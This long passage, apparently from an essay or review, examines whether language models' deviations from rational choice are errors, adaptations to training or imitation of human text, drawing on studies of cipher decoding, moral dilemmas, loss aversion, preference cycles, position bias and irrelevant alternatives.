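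Data can also go out of date. Suppose 100 observations come from a time when the true mean was 2, and the mean then falls to 1. The sample mean has an error of 1.36, while half the sample mean has an error of 0.09. If the mean instead rises to 4, the errors are 4.36 and 9.09. More observations from the old period would hardly change these figures. A changing world therefore favours rules whose bias happens to point in the direction of the change, rather than simple rules as such.

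Investment data are scarce and can go out of date. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a study of seven investment problems that compared 14 optimizing methods with dividing the money equally among the available funds. The optimizing methods used the previous ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month, while the equal split used no data. None of the 14 consistently earned better returns than the equal split. The study doesn't show how much of this was due to changes in the market, because ten years of monthly returns is only 120 observations, which would be a small sample even if the market never changed.

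## What trained networks are adapted to, and what they merely imitate

An investor who splits money equally among funds has an obvious environment, the market, and researchers can check the habit against market returns. A language model's environment is harder to identify, because developers train the model in several successive settings and people then use it in a different one. A habit that raised the model's score in training may be useless or harmful to its users.

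*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the psychologist John Anderson's idea that a cognitive system is characterized by its goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and the limits on its computation. For a language model, these are the training task, the training data and the network's architecture. Biologists explain animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food. An adaptation can also do harm after conditions change, as the human taste for fatty food does where such food is plentiful.

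A language model typically goes through three training environments. The habits in this table are illustrations, not findings:

| Environment | What training rewards | A habit that would fit | Where the habit would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | A high probability for the next token | Leaning towards common phrases when unsure | Copying out an odd sentence exactly |
| Human raters | Answers that people prefer | Advising caution | Cases where doing nothing is worse |
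| Scored tasks | Answers that pass an automatic check | Treating every question as an exercise with one right answer | A user whose choice of words is a hint |

A network normally does not learn from the setting in which it is used, but that setting is the one that matters under Gigerenzer's definition of ecological rationality. A network can therefore be well adapted to its training without being ecologically rational.

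In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) suggest that developers could keep the biases that work well in real use and remove the rest. They acknowledge that the same bias can help in one context and hurt in another, and that someone has to decide what counts as working well.

Even on questions of fact, a network can fit its corpus without fitting the world. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary debate over military spending, in which there are four arguments for raising it and six against. Three collections of text each contain all four arguments in favour but only two of those against, and each of the other four objections appears in just one collection. The arguments in favour therefore appear 12 times and the objections 10 times,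 so a network that learns from frequency will lean towards higher spending. The paper offers a theory rather than an experiment, but the logic is sound, because repeated text is more likely to come next and next-token prediction therefore does not train a network to discount the repetition.

### Probable answers to the same task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, shifts letters by 13 places, and people use it online to hide spoilers. Each coded letter stands for exactly one original letter, so decoding it needs no judgment about what is likely.

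McCoy and colleagues predicted that a network trained on next-word prediction would decode probable sentences better than improbable ones. To make the improbable ones, they replaced some words in sentences from a news site with unlikely words of the same length, then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the jumbled ones. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent when it was improbable.

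GPT-4's mistakes also tended towards common text. It decoded "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users", and when asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, which appears more often in writing.

Bayes' rule explains the pattern. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

If a network could apply the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and how common the right one was wouldn't matter. But suppose its decoding is imperfect, and the coded text seems 20 times as likely given the right sentence as given a similar, more ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is 50 times as common, the odds favour it by 2.5 to 1. Relying on the prior improves predictions on average across the corpus, just as shrinking an estimate towards zero reduced its error when data were scarce. It fails when someone deliberately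 picks improbable sentences, as McCoy and colleagues did, or when a user needs an unusual name or clause reproduced exactly.

Another behavior they found is harder to defend. GPT-4 was much better at decoding rot-13 than rot-2, a cipher that is no more complicated, but rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The network seems to have learned the common cases without fully learning the general rule. That may be the best use of limited capacity when the other cases are so rare in the corpus, but users still get wrong answers in those cases.

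Training on scored tasks changed these results without fully reversing them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. It was about equally good at common and rare versions of the same task. For example, it scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. The model also did better on common tasks than on rare ones when the problems were harder. For example, it sorted lists of words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

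These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that a later environment can add a skill while leaving an earlier habit in place. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting a model run code, which would remove probability from the decoding step.

### A habit acquired in chatbot tuning

Some deviations seem to come from neither the corpus nor the people who wrote it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to models and people. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was worded the other way round.

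The researchers then compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost, the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version that had only been pretrained did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. One possible explanation is that "no" often sounds like the cautious answer, and companies and raters prefer cautious chatbots. The comparison can't confirm this, because chatbot tuning combines written examples with human ratings. If the explanation is right, the habit of answering "no" suits the raters but not a user who asks "Should I stay out of it?", since "no" then recommends getting involved.

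### Imitation as a third reading

A language model may deviate from rational choice only because it learned from text by people who deviated in the same way. This is a third explanation, besides error and adaptation, that neither programme had to consider for people.

Imitation also fits a network to its corpus, but unlike the lean towards probable text, it depends on human examples or descriptions of the deviation being copied. The network did not need to see anyone misread "Copyright" as "Prophetic" to make that mistake.

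Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the origin of biases by swapping tuning data between models. They used two pretrained networks, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different collections of instructions and answers. Itzhak and his colleagues tuned each network separately on each collection, three times with different random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt that adds a biasing element, such as an anchor.

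Models built on the same pretrained network had more similar bias scores than models tuned on the same data, which is evidence against the tuning data as the source of the biases. On a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretrained network scored 0.10, while grouping them by tuning data scored 0.03. Even 0.10 is low, so models built on the same network still differed a good deal. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned. This replication is important because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training text, and either could explain why their biases differ.

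This need not conflict with the finding that chatbot tuning creates biases, because Itzhak and colleagues compared two sets of tuning data, whereas Cheung and colleagues compared tuning with no tuning. One bias Itzhak and colleagues measured was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither showed much bias. After their original tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50, and most of the versions tuned on swapped data kept the same direction. Tuning may therefore bring out a bias whose direction depends on pretraining. The study did not test tuning on human ratings or scored tasks, which could have larger effects than instruction data.

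In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predicted about 26 million responses by 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, a network that had only been pretrained predicted the responses slightly better than the versions developers had tuned from it. This counts against the conjecture that training on human ratings makes a model's choices more human-like.

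A deviation that originates in pretraining is not necessarily imitation, because a network can also learn one from the statistics of its text. A pretraining origin can even fit all three readings. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines models that learn from past payoffs listed in a prompt. They tend to favour options that did well relative to the alternatives, sometimes over options that paid more. Preliminary evidence suggests that this happens without any tuning. In earlier work, the bias almost disappeared when the prompt told models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing. This suggests that the models could do the calculation but did not apply it unprompted, which is little evidence of where the bias came from.

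### Copying choices described in a prompt

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily models adopt choices that a prompt attributes to people. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, and treated each run as one participant.

In their first study, the prompt introduced two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In half the runs, it included examples of people preferring Tenits, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In the other half, the currencies were swapped. The models then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas at even odds. When the sure amount was 10, the models accepted it in the currency people preferred but not in the other in 37.5 per cent of runs. When it was 5, they did so in 17 per cent.

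This could be rational, since people might have a good reason to prefer one currency. If a Tenit is worth t and a Tana is worth a, the lottery is worth 5t + 5a on average, so anyone who values Tenits more should choose 10 Tenits for sure over the lottery. But choosing 5 Tenits over the lottery loses 5a in expected value, however much one prefers Tenits. The 17 per cent were therefore copying a preference even where it could not justify their choice.

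The second study reversed the amounts, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would make that choice, so it reveals no preference. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and less so as the cost rose. In every run, GPT-4o's written answer contained the inference that people preferred that currency. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat this as a failure of logic, but their prompt also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". The study would be stronger evidence of such a failure without that statement, because a reader who trusted it would take the examples as illustrations of a real preference, much as some people take "bank teller" to exclude feminists.

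The third study concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers measure it with a coefficient λ, which is 2 if a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. The models read about an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that paid $6 for a win and cost between $2 and $7 for a loss. The models then made the same choices. GPT-4o's average λ was 1.22 to 1.26 after it read about loss-averse people and 1.07 after it read about people who sought gains. Qwen's averages were 1.74 and about 0.93, respectively.

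Whether the invented experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, but the invented results were strong enough to be informative even with 43 participants. For every bet, the share of people who accepted was 40 percentage points higher in the gain-seeking version than in the loss-averse one, and with 43 participants the margin of error on each share is at most about 15 points. A better objection is that other people's choices, however many, are a poor reason to turn down a favourable bet.

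Copying also had a larger effect on GPT-4o when the possible loss was $5, so that rejecting the bet gave up a little expected value, than when it was $6 and rejecting gave up nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that the models were already slightly loss-averse, which would make them least sure about the $5 bet. When GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, the reported behaviour affected only the bet with equal gains and losses.

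In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of a real review of research on loss aversion:

| Average λ reported for people | GPT-4o's λ afterwards | Qwen's λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

A third abstract, which reported a λ of 1.31, had an effect between these two. With no abstract, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. The full articles had a similar but smaller effect, producing values of 1.52 and 1.08 for the reviews in the table. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because models adopt the bias even from a text that describes it as a bias.

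The instructions weaken that conclusion. They required the models to answer using "only" the information provided, and an abstract about how people treat losses gives no other guidance on whether to accept a bet. A model that answered like the people in the abstract may just have been following instructions. All the copying in these four studies also took place within a prompt, so they don't show that networks acquire loss aversion from psychology papers during training.

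### Shortcuts used as tools and shortcuts absorbed from text

*Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model might come to use a heuristic. In "instrumental" use, the model takes a shortcut when full calculation is too demanding and calculates in full when it isn't. In "mimetic absorption", the model has picked up the shortcut from human data and uses it whether or not it helps.

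Researchers first gave GPT-4-Turbo the Linda problem with other women's names, and it never broke the conjunction rule in 100 attempts. They then showed it a paragraph about a particular interest, said a named woman had written it, and asked whether she was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and the interest. The model chose the conjunction 73 per cent of the time. This suggests it had learned the answer to a famous problem without learning to apply the rule elsewhere. It corrected itself after a reminder that everyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter one.

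In another version, the model had to say whether a woman with the occupation or one with both the occupation and the interest was more likely to have written the paragraph. It chose the longer description 96 per cent of the time. That would be the right answer if the question were taken to ask which kind of person is more likely to write such a paragraph, since an accountant who loves gardening is more likely to write about gardening than accountants in general are. The 73 per cent cannot be defended this way, because that question was about the woman rather than the paragraph.

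Mukherjee and Chang looked for instrumental use in a number game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to a set fraction of the average, such as 0.9. No sensible player names more than 90. If everyone realizes this, no one should name more than 81. After n rounds of this reasoning the limit is 100 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches the standard answer of zero as n grows. They told the models to stop after a fixed number of rounds and said that all the other players were copies with the same instructions. After 26 rounds the limit is about 6.5. More than 55 per cent of GPT-4-Turbo's answers were 0.1 or lower, and GPT-4's answers averaged 1.

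GPT-4 gave the stock answer, zero, more often than GPT-4-Turbo, which can take in far more text at once. Both gave it more often as the number of rounds became large. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the models switch to a shortcut when their resources run short. However, the calculation is short enough for either model, and telling them they had room for long answers made no consistent difference. Mukherjee and Chang also point out that published explanations of the game give zero as the answer. If the models had memorized that answer and gave it whenever their calculation went wrong, the results would be much the same. Testing them on a game whose standard answer is harder to produce than the calculation would distinguish the two explanations.

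### Telling the three readings apart

The readings differ most clearly in what they predict when researchers change the training:

| Change in training | The deviation is an error | It is an adaptation | It is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward actual outcomes, so that the deviation is costly in some situations and useful in others | It persists wherever the feedback does not expose it | It fades where it is costly and stays where it is useful | It begins by following what people did, whatever it costs |
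| Change how often events or numbers occur, with no human choices in the data | It stays the same | It changes with the frequencies | It is absent throughout |
| Remove examples and descriptions of the deviation from the corpus | It stays | It stays | It disappears |

Networks that meta-learned a heuristic only in environments that favoured it pass the cost test for adaptation. Changing the cost within a prompt is a much weaker test, because the Tenits are imaginary and the network loses nothing by choosing badly. People may also take more care when more is at stake, and a network that copied them well would copy that too. The drop from 37.5 to 17 per cent is therefore consistent with both imitation and a sensible use of other people's preferences, although the remaining 17 per cent are hard to explain except as imitation or error.

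Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, came close to running the test of frequencies. They trained a small language model on a million calculations of the kind needed to find a gamble's expected value, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The training data contained no ordinary text and no human choices. In one version of the data, small amounts were much more common than large ones, as they are in payments from British bank accounts, and most probabilities were close to 0 or 1. In another version, all amounts and probabilities were equally common.

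With the realistic frequencies, the network's internal representation of money resembled the curve that Kahneman and Tversky used to explain the two gambles, even though the network had no human examples to copy. Each further unit of gain or loss made less difference, and losses made more difference than gains (1.4 times as much, against about 2.25 in people). The evenly spread numbers produced a less human-like curve. Perhaps the network learned to distinguish common small amounts more finely than rare large ones.

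Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used the network's representations to predict human choices; the network itself made no choices. In the larger of their two sets of risky choices, the model explained 70.8 per cent of the variation when the network was trained on numbers with realistic frequencies, 69.3 per cent when it was trained on evenly spread numbers, and 21 per cent when it was untrained. Most of the improvement came from learning arithmetic, and realistic frequencies added little. The experiment shows that something like loss aversion can arise without imitation, though in a large language model it may arise differently.

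The lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas is unlikely to be copied from people, because people don't show it. GPT-4's preference for ordinary sentences is probably not copied either. It can count as an adaptation if we judge it by the corpus and as an error if we judge it by what the user asked for, even though its cause is the same in both cases.

For deviations that models share with people, the decisive experiment would be to retrain models on altered text, as Lampinen and colleagues proposed. It would have to treat human examples of a bias separately from descriptions of it, because descriptions can strengthen or weaken the bias. An abstract about loss aversion made GPT-4o more loss-averse, while the many published discussions of the Linda problem probably taught GPT-4-Turbo the right answer. Removing psychology papers from the training text might therefore make a model less loss-averse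 but worse at the Linda problem.

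## Inconsistent preferences in language models: noise, context or several orderings

A language model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may have cyclic preferences, or it may have given one of the three answers by chance. Models also change their answers with the context, sometimes for good reason. To tell these cases apart, researchers need repeated choices and a theory of how noise affects them.

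### From forced choices to a fitted utility

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected such choices from 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, then showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a selection, by default about 9,000. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

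They then fitted a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a fresh random draw each time x comes up, from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The outcome with the higher draw wins, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the two means are one unit apart and both variances are 1, x wins 76 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and the researchers then test these on pairs that the procedure has not used.

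The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred option in 92 per cent of the pairs not used for fitting, compared with 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. The values that larger models put on gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

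On one of their measures, however, larger models looked less like ideal rational agents. They discounted future rewards in a more human way, at a rate that falls as the delay grows. Someone who discounts like this may prefer 110 euros in 31 days to 100 euros in 30, and then switch to the 100 euros when the 30 days are up.

The low rate of cycles also depends on the list of outcomes. The list includes a ceramic mug, $5,000 and the discovery of a new particle, so three outcomes chosen at random are seldom close in value. Cycles are most likely when outcomes are close in value, so a model could rank very different outcomes consistently and still be erratic about similar ones.

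### Transitivity when choices are noisy

Transitivity was originally a rule for definite preferences, and there are several ways to extend it to percentages. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires in addition that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two figures:

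P(A over C) ≥ max[ P(A over B), P(B over C) ].

Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires A to beat C at least 80 per cent of the time. A rate of 60 per cent would violate this condition, even though A would still win most of the time and there would be no cycle.

The strong condition follows from a simple model in which each option has a fixed score and every choice adds independent noise of the same kind to each score. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and a larger gap means the higher-scoring option is chosen more often.

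But the strong condition can fail even when nothing is wrong with the preferences. Someone torn between a week in Paris and a week in Rome might pick each half the time, but always pick Paris with a free coffee over Paris without one. The strong condition then implies that they must always pick Paris with a coffee over Rome, which is absurd. The assumption about noise is wrong here, because a mood that makes Paris attractive also makes Paris with a coffee attractive.

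The condition can also fail if some options vary more in appeal than others. Suppose B is always worth 2 and C always worth 1, while A is worth 5.5 on average with a standard deviation of 6.7. Then A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C every time, and A beats C only 75 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model allows this because each option has its own variance. It does not allow the 60 per cent in the earlier example, because with independent normal noise A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C, here 70 per cent.

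So a breach of the strong condition shows that one theory of noise is wrong, and neither research programme has to call it an error. A cycle among majority choices is more serious. Kahneman and Tversky's followers would count it as an error, since no utility function can represent it. Gigerenzer could reply that the Minimalist rule produces cycles and still predicted city sizes almost as well as its rivals. (Whether anyone can exploit a cycle is a separate question.)

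### Several orderings in one model

A cycle can also arise from orderings that are each perfectly consistent. Suppose a chooser uses each of these three orderings a third of the time:

| Ordering, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

A beats B in two of the three rows, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for voters, but it also applies to a single adviser who ranks three hotels by price for one guest, by location for another and by comfort for a third. Each guest gets consistent advice, and the cycle appears only when someone pools the answers.

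A mixture of orderings can also explain the milder violation. A chooser who uses the ordering ABC 60 per cent of the time, BCA 20 per cent, CAB 10 per cent and CBA 10 per cent produces exactly the figures of 70, 80 and 60 per cent.

The several-orderings explanation is testable because it limits how strong a cycle can be. No single ordering can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each ordering agrees with at most two of the three. Under a fixed mixture of orderings, the percentages of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A can therefore add up to at most 200. A cycle in which every majority is 80 per cent adds up to 240, so no fixed mixture can produce it. The criterion would have to depend on the pair being compared, as when the adviser compares two expensive hotels on comfort and two cheap ones on location.

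In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, with four versions of the instructions.

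They measured how far triples of items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity on average, and compared this with the shortfall expected from noise around a single ordering. In nearly all cases the observed shortfall was significantly larger, even when they kept the instructions and the order of the options fixed. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

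This rules out noise that is independent and of the same kind for every item but, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge, not noise shared by similar options, such as Paris with and without the coffee. Their moral dilemmas contain similar pairs, since each person is defined by a type, such as an athlete, and by whether he or she is crossing legally.

The labels may also have contributed. The published algorithm draws two random letters as labels for each pair and keeps them through all the instructions and both orders. A model that favours some letters over others would lean towards the same item whenever that pair came up, which could break the strong condition even if its preferences about the items were consistent. Drawing new letters for every question would remove this doubt.

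The second half of the study avoids the problem with the letters because it tests predictions on new pairs, which a random preference for letters would not help to predict. Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five orderings per model, each with its own weight and share of random answers, and tested them on pairs not used in the fit. The mixture usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

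To count the orderings, they used a measure that gives less weight to rarely used ones. Human answers to the moral dilemmas, for example, came out as three orderings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which count as 2.57. The table compares this count with the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, in percentage points beyond what noise would explain:

| Model and task | Effective number of orderings | Excess shortfall |
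|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, jokes | 3.12 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, city populations | 1.11 | 0.02 |

OLMo's answers about half-lives violated the condition about as badly as DeepSeek's moral choices did, but a single ordering fit them best, so several orderings cannot explain every violation. The last row shows that an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

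Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple orderings in the moral task as plural values, which a network might learn from millions of authors who disagree. The human data fit this idea. The most common ordering favors sparing children and pregnant women, while the second favors sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law. Since these choices come mostly from different people, each person could have been consistent, and a network that imitated all of them could still reproduce the cycles in their combined choices. But Gemma 3 12B's two orderings matched neither of these human orderings, so the model was not simply copying these two groups.

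City populations have only one correct ordering, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Researchers in both programmes would call this an error, because the orderings contradict the facts (correspondence) as well as each other (coherence). A mixture of orderings can therefore reflect muddled knowledge as easily as plural values, and the statistics alone do not show which.

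The switching is also hard to defend as a response to context if it happens when the prompt stays the same. A model that answers without reasoning computes one fixed probability for each prompt, so it cannot be moving between orderings from run to run. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several. A better test would state the criterion in the prompt, for example "spare the youngest". If the cycles disappeared, the model had been filling in a criterion that the question left open, which would be defensible on an ecological account. If they remained, they would count as errors under both programmes.

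### One property in seven steps

Philosophers have objected that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. GPT-4o's 92 per cent accuracy on pairs not used in the fitting partly answers this objection, but those pairs came from the same 500 outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether preferences carry over to slightly altered outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

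The study used outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one property, such as the quality of a generator. Each outcome and its six versions formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after checks by people and by GPT-5.5. Each model then chose 20 times between each step and each of 30 other statements. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the outcome as it improved. A curve passed if it never fell.

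On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5 per cent of the curves passed. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. A model could thus prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to some other statement, and that statement to step 5. Kahneman and Tversky's followers would recognize this pattern, since people also obey the conjunction rule more often when they see both options together. Anyone defending the pattern as an adaptation would have to argue that the model preferred the supposedly worse step, but in direct comparisons it rarely did.

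The test is strict, since a single small dip is enough to fail a curve. On average, though, the closest never-falling curve explained 93 per cent of the variation. GLM-4.5's pretrained version passed only 10.1 per cent of the time, perhaps because the researchers scored it by its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts.

A flat curve also passes, so a model that always answered "A" would score 100 per cent, because it would choose the ladder's outcome half the time at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent with reasoning, but its average curve was notably flat, so its score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements. Counting only curves that end higher than they begin would distinguish models that prefer the improvements from models that are indifferent to them.

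The main results on size and reasoning come from three versions of GPT-5.4:

| Version | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score at every size, but the middle-sized version scored higher than the largest both with and without reasoning. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning, scored 60 per cent, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with scale and that reasoning matters more.

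The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Reasoning added only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Even within GPT-5.4, going from Nano to Mini without reasoning added 29 points, more than reasoning added to either of the two larger versions. In all three versions, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend (from 82.3 to 70.0 per cent for Mini), so some of the gain may have come from flatter curves.

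Ajayi and colleagues also found the lowest scores for religion and personal freedom and the highest for life and species. They suggest that models reproduce contradictions in texts about subjects on which people disagree, which would be the imitation reading. But religion had only one ladder and personal freedom three, too few to tell whether the low scores came from divisive subjects or awkwardly written ladders.

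These results need not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who tested whether models could rank very different outcomes. The ladders used small changes, which a model might handle badly even if it ranks very different outcomes well.

### The order of the options

In both studies the models only said what they would prefer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. One set of choices used 200 questions, mostly from Quora, and another used work assignments from a range of occupations.

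More capable models were less likely to have cycles on the Quora questions (correlation −0.67). But some models strongly favoured a task because it was listed first or because it was listed second. Without the six models most affected by this, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the work assignments, the correlation without the seven most affected models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

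Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models, because they consider intransitive choices incoherent whether position or an inconsistent utility function causes them. This goes too far, because an agent that is indifferent between two tasks can always choose whichever is listed first without violating any axiom. If an experimenter shuffles the order, the agent's choices will look random and a quarter of the triples will form cycles. The trend might therefore mean that more capable models have stronger preferences, which Wang and colleagues also found, rather than more consistent ones.

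Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use position to express indifference. On pairs where GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders of each pair turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted this way predicted held-out choices much better.

But averaging over the two orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model favours X over Y on the merits by odds of 3 to 1, and coming first multiplies an option's odds by 20. The model then picks X 98 per cent of the time when X comes first (odds of 60 to 1) and 13 per cent when it comes second (odds of 3 to 20). The average is 56 per cent, so the model looks almost indifferent. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root cancels the effect of position and recovers the odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A user who lists Y first will still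 get Y 87 per cent of the time.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models a series of choices between two investment portfolios, stating the expected return and standard deviation of each. In some questions the two portfolios were identical. Llama 3.1 8B split its answers to these most evenly between the two positions, at about 58 to 42 on average, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet gave nearly all its answers to one position. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because both answers buy the same portfolio, but the same preference for one position can decide a close choice when the portfolios differ.

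Sensitivity to position differs from the hotel adviser's sensitivity to context. A guest who mentions a tight budget gives a reason to rank hotels by price, and an adviser that ignored the remark would be more consistent but less useful. The order of two hotels is usually no evidence of which is better. But people often list their favourite first, and a model could have learned this from text. In that case, telling the model that a coin toss decided the order should remove the effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tended to favour opposite positions, which weakens this defence because they probably learned from much the same text.

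Researchers could also test whether a model chooses by position because it is indifferent or despite having a preference. They could slightly improve the option in the less favoured position and look at the answers without correcting for position. An indifferent agent should switch to the improved option. If a model keeps choosing by position as the improvement grows, both programmes would call that an error, unless the order carries information.

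### A third option that nobody should choose

Buchanan and Foster found few cycles after correcting for position. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third in 85.7 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Every model also favoured portfolios with a higher return and lower risk.

The models did much worse on independence from irrelevant alternatives, which is a different rule from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that adding a third option leave the odds between the first two unchanged. The added portfolio had a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, so there was no reason to choose it. For each comparison, Buchanan and Foster calculated the score

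2 / (1 + F),

where F is the factor by which the odds changed, in whichever direction. Unchanged odds score 1, and a threefold change scores 0.5.

| Model | Transitivity | Independence from irrelevant alternatives | Factor by which one more point of expected return multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.04 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 1.48 |
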